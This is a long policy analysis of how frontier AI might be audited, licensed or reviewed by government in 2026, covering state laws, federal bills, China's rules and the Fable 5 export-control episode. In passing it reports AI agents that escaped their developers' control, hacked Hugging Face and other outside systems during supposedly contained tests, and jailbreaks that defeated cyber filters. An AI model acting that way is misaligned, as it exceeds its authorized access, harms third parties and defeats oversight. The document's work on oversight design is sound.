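Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories need an outside evaluator to assess a model unless it is as safe as one they have already assessed, or they looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

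New York's law was quite different from California's until an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two into line, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois then went further than either. Its law requires audits of frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. The auditor reports on whether the developer followed its framework, how it could improve, and whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

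The developer can redact this report before anyone in government sees it, whether to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It then publishes the redacted report and sends it to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. This is a serious weakness because the law is meant to spare the public from having to trust developers.

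California nearly adopted a stronger rule in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026 and let the attorney general demand the unredacted reports, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he said he objected to strict standards that were based on a model's size and took too little account of whether it was used in a high-risk setting. The veto is therefore weak evidence against audits.

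In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about auditors. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, private bodies that check developers against safety standards. The other creates a state registry by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not audit compliance with state AI rules. As Xinhua describes them, these laws regulate who may audit but do not require frontier developers to be audited. The Assure Act, a bill proposed in December, would go further and place outside auditors inside major AI companies, as Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

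International promises are looser. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers said they would consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". A signatory could keep that promise with very little outside testing.

### Trade secrets and cost

An auditor with deep access could leak a company's secrets, or lose them to a hacker. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The worst case for an AI developer would be the theft of its model weights.

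Advocates answer that banks and defense companies already let outsiders inspect sensitive material. Auditors can work in the company's own offices on monitored devices, and the company can log every file they open and divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. Newer tools let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the company the test questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. These precautions work well for documents and interviews but are less reassuring for AAL-3, where long-term auditors and many subcontractors would need access to every model.

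Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at Illinois's threshold. Staff time and delays may well cost more than the auditor's fee, and they would hit smaller developers hardest. This is a good reason to reserve the higher levels for the most advanced companies, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

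After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, METR examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyze this evidence, about as much as Brundage and colleagues expected an entire AAL-1 audit to cost. Brundage and colleagues' estimates may therefore be too low for any audit that involves reading large numbers of agents' logs. OpenAI also had to raise METR's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. So an auditor needs the company's practical help as well as its permission.

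### Missing standards

Financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules, but there are no agreed rules for judging whether a frontier model is safe. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) object in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's two laws partly because the state would get its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

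Illinois avoids the problem by auditing each developer against its own framework. But developers word some of their commitments so loosely that almost any behavior would satisfy them. Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 example in which Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, wording that no auditor could find it had breached. Homewood and colleagues want developers to commit to specific actions under specific conditions. Under a mandatory audit, developers have a reason to do the opposite, because the audit is easier to pass if they promise less.

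Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulation contains few substantive standards. They propose an oversight body modeled on the one that supervises US financial auditors, which would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw credentials from bad auditors. They would keep the goals of an audit stable and let the methods change with the technology. In the meantime, auditors can use an early standard called AEF-1, which requires them to disclose financial conflicts, among other things. Waiting for complete standards is also a flawed approach because people are unlikely to write good rules for audits that nobody has tried.

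### False assurance

A clean audit could also leave the public more confident than it should be. Developers change their systems constantly, and Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. METR had to use AI to read the Hugging Face evidence, and Hall and Thompson write that METR ended up with doubts about whether the AI's reports were truthful.

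Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its assurance level and the conditions under which its findings hold. A certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level when the developer made an important change, and automated monitoring would watch for such changes. These measures would help careful readers, such as insurers and large customers, but would probably do less for the public. Many people still believe that a financial audit rules out fraud, though auditors have never promised this and have long struggled with the misunderstanding.

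AAL-1 and AAL-2, the levels advocates want first, rely on the company's honesty, so a determined liar could pass either. Even so, these audits make lying harder, because the company has to mislead an expert who can question its staff. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers things they haven't told senior management. Employees may also stay silent because they fear retaliation or would profit from a successful launch, so Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection.

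An auditor that finds a serious problem can't make the developer fix it. Homewood and colleagues list carrying on as planned among the options for a company that fails a review. In Illinois, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum for a first violation is about the price of an AAL-2 audit, and a developer in a close race might lose far more by delaying a launch.

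## The case for licensing

An Illinois developer that gets a bad audit can release its model anyway and risk a fine. Under a licensing law, it would need the government's permission first. Supporters want this because some of the harms they fear can't be undone or paid for. A court can make a company compensate customers whose data it leaked, but it can't do much for the victims of an engineered pandemic.

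Licensing also moves the burden of proof to the developer, which must show that its model is safe enough before it can go ahead. Normally a developer may go ahead unless someone shows that its model is dangerous. The difference matters most when the evidence is thin, as it often is for a new frontier model. If a few weeks of tests find nothing alarming but can't rule much out, the developer may release the model under the normal rule but not under a licensing law.

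### Why fines and lawsuits may not be enough

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and would earn an extra $20 billion by launching a model now instead of next year, and the model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so society should expect to lose from the launch unless customers gain far more than the company does. But the company can't pay more than it owns. Even if the victims always sued and won, its expected loss would be 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, so it would still expect to gain $15 billion by launching.

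Raising the fine doesn't help here, because the company already stands to lose everything. A licensing office could refuse permission if it knew about the 1%.

Supporters add that refusing a safe model is a less serious mistake than approving a dangerous one, because the office can reverse a refusal a few months later but can't undo a catastrophe. This argument is persuasive for models that might kill a great many people. It is less so for others, because delay can also do permanent harm. A patient might die waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to find. Supporters therefore tend to want licenses for only a few models. Anderljung and colleagues thought in 2023 that licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI work, and that it would be too burdensome for the systems of that year.

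### The firm, the training run and the release

A company license works like a bank's charter. The government checks the people in charge, the security and the procedures, then lets the company operate under supervision. A training license covers one planned run, and a release license covers one finished model.

| License for | What the applicant has to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Competent staff, good security, a safety framework that people follow | A well-run firm can still build a dangerous model |
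| The training run | What the model will probably be able to do, how the developer will contain it, when it would stop | Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet |
| The release | Test results, safeguards and a safety case for this particular model | The developer may already have used the model internally for months |

A law could require all three. Because the firm would already be licensed, the office would not have to examine the firm's security from scratch for every model.

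Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the best-known case for regulating companies rather than individual models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They think training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, partly because developers now get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer. Some risks, such as weak security or reckless internal use, also don't belong to any single model. They suggest that a rule could apply to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research, perhaps $1 billion a year, which would spare small firms. Their argument is about whom a rule should cover, so it applies equally well to disclosure rules and licenses.

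### One application from filing to revocation

The application below is invented, but some of its steps come from the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026.

A developer wants to offer a new model to the public through an app. The developer sends the licensing office a hash of the weights, along with its test results, a description of its safeguards and a safety case. Government evaluators repeat some of the tests and try to break the safeguards. The biology filters hold up, but after two days the evaluators find a jailbreak that gets past the cybersecurity filters, and the model writes working attacks.

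The office grants a license with conditions. Only vetted security teams may use the model's hacking abilities, and the public version must block them completely. The weights must stay on the developer's servers. The developer must report serious incidents within 72 hours, the limit in the FRONTIER Act, and must ask the office again before giving the model important new tools. If the office had refused the license, it would have had to give its reasons, and the developer could have fixed the filters and reapplied or challenged the decision in court.

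Three months later, users find a way around the new filters, and the office suspends public access. Under the FRONTIER Act, a government order to suspend a model has to describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers any model the developer makes by modifying the original, so the developer can't avoid it by training the model a little further and renaming it. The office restores access if the developer repairs the filters. If the developer turns out to have hidden the problem, the office revokes the license and the developer has to switch the model off, which it can still do because the license required it to keep the weights on its own servers.

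A licensing law also has to specify what happens if the office misses its deadline. If the model is approved automatically, an understaffed office will let through models it hasn't examined, and supporters will lose most of what they want from a license. They therefore need a missed deadline to count as a refusal. Because that rule lets the office block a model without ever giving a reason, they also need the office to have enough staff to decide on time.

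### From Altman's testimony to the 2026 bills

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. Microsoft also proposed licenses that month, in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, for both the most capable models and the data centers that run them. Anderljung and colleagues published their more cautious proposal in July.

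In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, released a framework for a law. Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. To keep a license, a company would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report harmful incidents. The body could audit the companies, and Congress would ensure that victims could sue them.

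The campaign group ControlAI went much further in *A Narrow Path* (2024) than Altman and the senators, who wanted licensing to make powerful AI safe enough to use. ControlAI wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It would require separate licenses to run large computing facilities, to train powerful models and to put such models to new uses.

By then licensing had lost support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government grew more worried about overregulation and opposed states' efforts to regulate frontier AI. Agreement began to form around a milder rule that developers should write and publish safety frameworks.

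A few members of Congress kept introducing bills to oversee advanced AI. The Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. In 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models. According to the security company ObjectSecurity, developers who deployed a covered model without meeting the program's requirements would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The bill also calls for a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and for options to manage superintelligence, including nationalization.

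Interest returned in the summer of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. Senator Adam Schiff of California compared AI to social media, writing that Congress had let the social media companies regulate themselves and that "We cannot fail here" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

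That month a broad coalition, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), the coalition asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, but not for licenses. A government can set binding standards and punish violations afterwards, as it does with most consumer products, so someone who supports tougher rules doesn't necessarily want developers to need permission in advance.

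### China's check before public release

China already reviews AI models before the public can use them. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. They apply to services open to the public that could shape opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes the main chatbots. Companies offering these services must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

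China's requirement is legally a filing, not a license, but officials test the models, and a company can't launch until they accept its filing. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials were testing models from Alibaba, ByteDance and others with batches of questions, many about politics and President Xi Jinping.

A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what the company has to check. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes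 questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing every political question.

China's regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. Chinese companies have built strong models under these rules, so a check before release doesn't have to halt an industry.

The Chinese system provides much less evidence about whether a license can prevent a catastrophe. It mostly screens for what a chatbot might say, and its 31 risks do not include helping someone build a biological weapon or evading human control. Its pass mark allows one bad answer in ten, which may be tolerable for offensive remarks but would be far too lax for instructions to make a pathogen. The rules also don't cover internal deployment, because they exempt models that a company uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

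### H.R. 9925 and the revised FRONTIER Act

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI (the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act), but none had become law.

Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July as H.R. 9925, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. The act licenses auditors, while a large developer only has to register, by naming its owners, offices and a contact person, and pay a fee. The developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without registering, but it doesn't have to prove anything about the model to register.

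The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts their developers by size, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. A developer is "large" if over three years it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It is "very large" if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The Office of Rep. Obernolte presents the spending test as a way to spare smaller innovators from federal red tape. Because a developer has to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, a lab that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would not have to register or hire an auditor, though it would still have to report serious incidents.

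Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safety measures were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. The government could see the full report, which Illinois's law does not guarantee. If the verifier recommended a fix, the developer would have 14 days to reply with its plans. Violations such as denying the verifier access or failing to file a report would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. Rejecting the verifier's advice is not a listed violation, although the regulator could write rules about when a fix becomes mandatory.

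The verifier would judge safety measures by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. By that standard, the model in the earlier example, with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, would pass if its expected benefits were $200 billion. Someone who supports licensing because some harms cannot be compensated would probably want a limit on the risk regardless of the benefits.

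Under H.R. 9925, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only after finding that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Because the burden of proof is on the government, H.R. 9925 is not a licensing law for AI developers.

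Trahan published a summary of a revised version of H.R. 9925 on November 19, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The revised bill still relies on independent verification organizations and contains no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The big change is that it leaves stronger state laws in place. The original bill aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

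### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

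The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also allow limits on how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

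| Proposal | Who tests | How the government can stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9925 (July) | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency order if the risk is imminent | Seeks uniform national standards |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | Can block dangerous models | Stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Can withhold approval | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Can block a release; emergency orders | Stay in force |

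Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, even though MONITOR is the one with the license. They have a point, because a license's value depends on the quality of the examination behind it. A government evaluator who has worked inside a company for a year may catch more than an office that must approve or reject a model based on a submitted file. But if the evaluators are unsure, MONITOR keeps the model unreleased by default, while under the SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the Secretary would have to decide to block the release. The sponsors could combine the two and require approval based on the findings of embedded evaluators.

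### Private or government testers

Supporters of private testing argue that technology changes faster than any law can. In a release published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which backs independent verification, argues for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology responds to a blueprint that relies on private assessors. It argues that because there are only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. A market of verifiers with so few customers also seems unlikely to become very competitive. But the institute warns that a requirement to pass government tests is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every frontier release.

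H.R. 9925 has a similar problem with its regulator. A critic on LessWrong points out in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* that one line in the bill's definitions creates the official responsible for writing the rules and licensing the verifiers. If companies needed the office's approval, a slow or understaffed office would hurt them, so the firms Congress wants to regulate would have good reason to support a generous budget for it.

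### Liability and state law

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an agent broke into another company's systems without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the victim could hold the developer responsible. Supporters of licensing have reason to want liability as well, because it covers the many harms that are small enough for a company to pay for and gives a developer a reason to keep looking for problems after it has its license.

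H.R. 9925 would let victims sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's willful misconduct caused it. Without some protection from lawsuits, few firms would risk certifying a model that might cause a billion dollars in damage. But this protection would also give verifiers less reason to be careful, since the main penalty left for carelessness would be the government revoking their license.

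Congress changed direction on state law within six months. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The coalition that wrote to the Senate that month objected to trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. By December, none of the three proposals overrode stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

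A developer with a federal license might still need permission from a state. California, for example, could add its own requirements, which could make it illegal to release a federally approved model there. Supporters see state rules as a safeguard in case the federal office is weak. But developers would not get a single set of rules, which was the main thing they hoped for from a national law.

### When the rules would start

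Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, and Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. If the president signed it in January 2027, most of its rules would begin in July 2028.

The most demanding rule in H.R. 9925, which would require very large developers to hire a verifier, could take even longer to come into force. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write regulations for verifiers. Developers would then have a year to hire one, starting on the day the department licensed the first verifier with room for a client. If that license came six months after the regulations, nobody would have to hire a verifier until about two years after the bill became law.

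Some delay is hard to avoid, since a new office would have no standards and few staff. The SAFE AI Act deals with this by giving the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers almost immediately. But Jacobs describes these as powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", so for the first year and a half the government itself would have to find such a danger before it could stop a model.

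## Government review by agreement, without a licensing law

In 2026, the US government had no licensing law for frontier models, but it was testing them before release and had influenced who could use them, mostly by agreement with the developers. Supporters of this approach, mainly in the Trump administration, think it is faster than a licensing office, easier to adjust as models change, and better able to use secret information.

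Supporters of review by agreement have a good case on speed, since CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 without waiting for a new law. Secrecy is another reason for this approach, especially when testing a model's hacking ability. To judge whether a model could break into a military network, testers may need to know where the network is weak, and a detailed public standard could reveal those weaknesses to attackers. Developers may also be more willing to show a dangerous prototype to officials who can't refuse them a license.

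President Trump gave a broader reason in his executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026): "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

| Date in 2026 | What the government wanted | Basis | Effect on releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 5 | Early access to models from three more developers | Agreements with each company | No power to block |
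| June 2 | Up to 30 days of early access | Executive order, voluntary for companies | No power to block |
| June 12 | No foreign access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license | Export control law | Anthropic withdrew both models; Fable 5 returned on July 1 |
| June 26 | A limited first release of GPT-5.6 | A request | Approved partners only, with wider release planned within weeks |
| August 1 | Deadline for agencies to design the early-access framework | The June order | Voluntary for companies |
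| September 29 | Internal controls and outside auditors | A signed pledge | None |
| December 3 | Dates for carrying out the pledge | A further pledge | None |

### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The May agreements added Google, Microsoft and xAI.

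CAISI tests models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with few or no safeguards, so evaluators can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. Experts from across government can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the results as information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that disliked CAISI's findings could still release the model.

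The public may now learn less from these tests. Soon after the June order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

### The June order and the August framework

Trump withdrew an earlier version of the order over concerns that it could make US companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The version he signed on June 2 gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary framework.

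Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides based on a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. The threshold is also classified, though officials may share their assessments with developers. If the model is over the threshold, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and they can choose the first outside users together.

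The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which may be much earlier than public release. News reports often miss this and describe them as the 30 days before public release. Anthropic gave its first partners Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. If the framework had existed, the government could have had the model from March 8, three months before the public got Fable 5.

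This part of the order also cannot be used to create a mandatory license, and the order gives nobody a right to sue. It covers hacking but not biological weapons or loss of human control. If a developer plans no release, there is no date from which to count the 30 days.

### How Anthropic lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks

The government's strongest action came before the framework was due, three days after Fable 5's public launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government had helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a license to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users'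 nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what prompted this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks says a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, found a jailbreak that could turn Fable 5 into a working cyber weapon. He says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

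Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the public accounts conflict. Outsiders can't tell from them how serious a danger the order stopped.

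On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Commerce let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that Commerce lifted all the controls on June 30 and that Fable 5 was back the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. While Anthropic's best product was off the market, the government thus gained a say in the company's future releases that no statute gave it.

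### Whether access to a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs an export license. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually needs. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered foreigners everywhere.

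The Commerce Department cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets it require a license if an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously been the basis for a worldwide ban on foreigners using an AI model.

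The main legal dispute is whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling such use an export is a considerable stretch, since the user gets an answer and never sees the weights or source code. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power.

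Commerce might reply that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. The Harvard essay doubts this argument would succeed, because the rules let companies share finished programs with foreigners in the United States even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out their source code. Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible. He thinks an answer that helps someone build attack software might itself count as controlled technology, though he doubts that this would justify banning all foreign access if Anthropic's filters worked.

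An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23, but the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. The courts may therefore not settle the question until the department imposes controls again.

Even if the order was lawful, export controls are a poor substitute for the power to stop a release. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. A developer that verified every user's nationality could obey the same order and still serve Americans, including criminals.

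### The GPT-5.6 preview

On the day Commerce partly reopened access to Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models with Sol as the flagship. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it first released the models to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were.

OpenAI told *Fortune* that it shared names and the government gave feedback. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government had approved all the first customers and that OpenAI expected to add more the following week. No order compelled OpenAI to wait, and it planned a general release "in the coming weeks".

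The request followed concerns at two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology. TechSpot, citing The Information, reports that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments got the models. Officials worried about attacks on critical public and military infrastructure.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company accepted the delay as the best route to a wider release while it helped the administration design a repeatable process.

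OpenAI loses sales when it can't sell a model, but its objection has some force. Sol had found bugs in two major browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack, and OpenAI judged that Sol fell short of the Critical level that Astra later reached. If the government delays models below that level without a public threshold of its own, developers can't predict which models it will delay or for how long. But OpenAI also acknowledged that its benchmarks can't capture every way people might misuse a model, and gave this as a reason for releasing Sol in phases. So the company agreed that Sol needed a gradual release but objected to the government's part in choosing who got access first.

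### The September accord and the December deadlines

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had admitted that their models had hacked outside organizations during tests that were supposed to be contained. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI), but Microsoft did not.

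The accord is under 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies promised strong internal controls in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and said they would make sure their AI didn't hack other systems "in unintended ways". Internal teams and an independent auditor or evaluator would check that they kept these promises. The accord has no penalties, but it leaves open turning these steps into law later.

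Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "a start". Elon Musk of xAI said the executives had essentially agreed to grade one another's homework.

To carry out the accord, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The force began work in October and told developers to report incidents.

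The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the six companies and the force agreed on several. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

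If the companies keep to this, all six will have auditors about three months after signing the accord, long before Illinois's compulsory audits begin. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published deadlines also don't cover what the auditors may see or who gets to read their findings. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an accounting firm on December 31 to read its safety policies.

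### What existing law allows

The administration has more legal tools than it used in June. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a Biden-era memorandum from the Institute for Law and AI, concludes that a president could not build a full licensing system without Congress, but that several existing laws could support part of one.

| Existing power | What it might allow | Main limit |
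|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Compel developers to report on training and safety tests; protect approved safety agreements between companies from antitrust suits | Congress has to keep renewing it, and the last renewal LawAI describes ran to September 2025 |
| Export controls | Require a license immediately, by private letter | Generally can't reach software already published to everyone |
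| Emergency economic powers | Require safety tests before companies sell AI services across borders | Need a declared emergency that comes largely from abroad; exempt "informational materials" |
| Conditions on federal contracts | Require contractors to get models reviewed before release | Companies can turn down federal money |
| Consumer protection law | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and settle in exchange for audits or the deletion of a model | Works case by case and suits weapons risks badly |

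President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety tests, and Trump ended that requirement on his first day back in office. The government could also use the act more cooperatively. Rival developers may fear antitrust suits if they agree on common safety standards or a slower pace of training, but the act gives them a defense if the president approves the agreement. LawAI thinks such agreements could work like a voluntary form of licensing.

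Most of these powers depend on some link to foreigners, federal money or national defense, and using them against AI developers would invite lawsuits. They may be most useful to the administration as a threat. When a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the June order's process.

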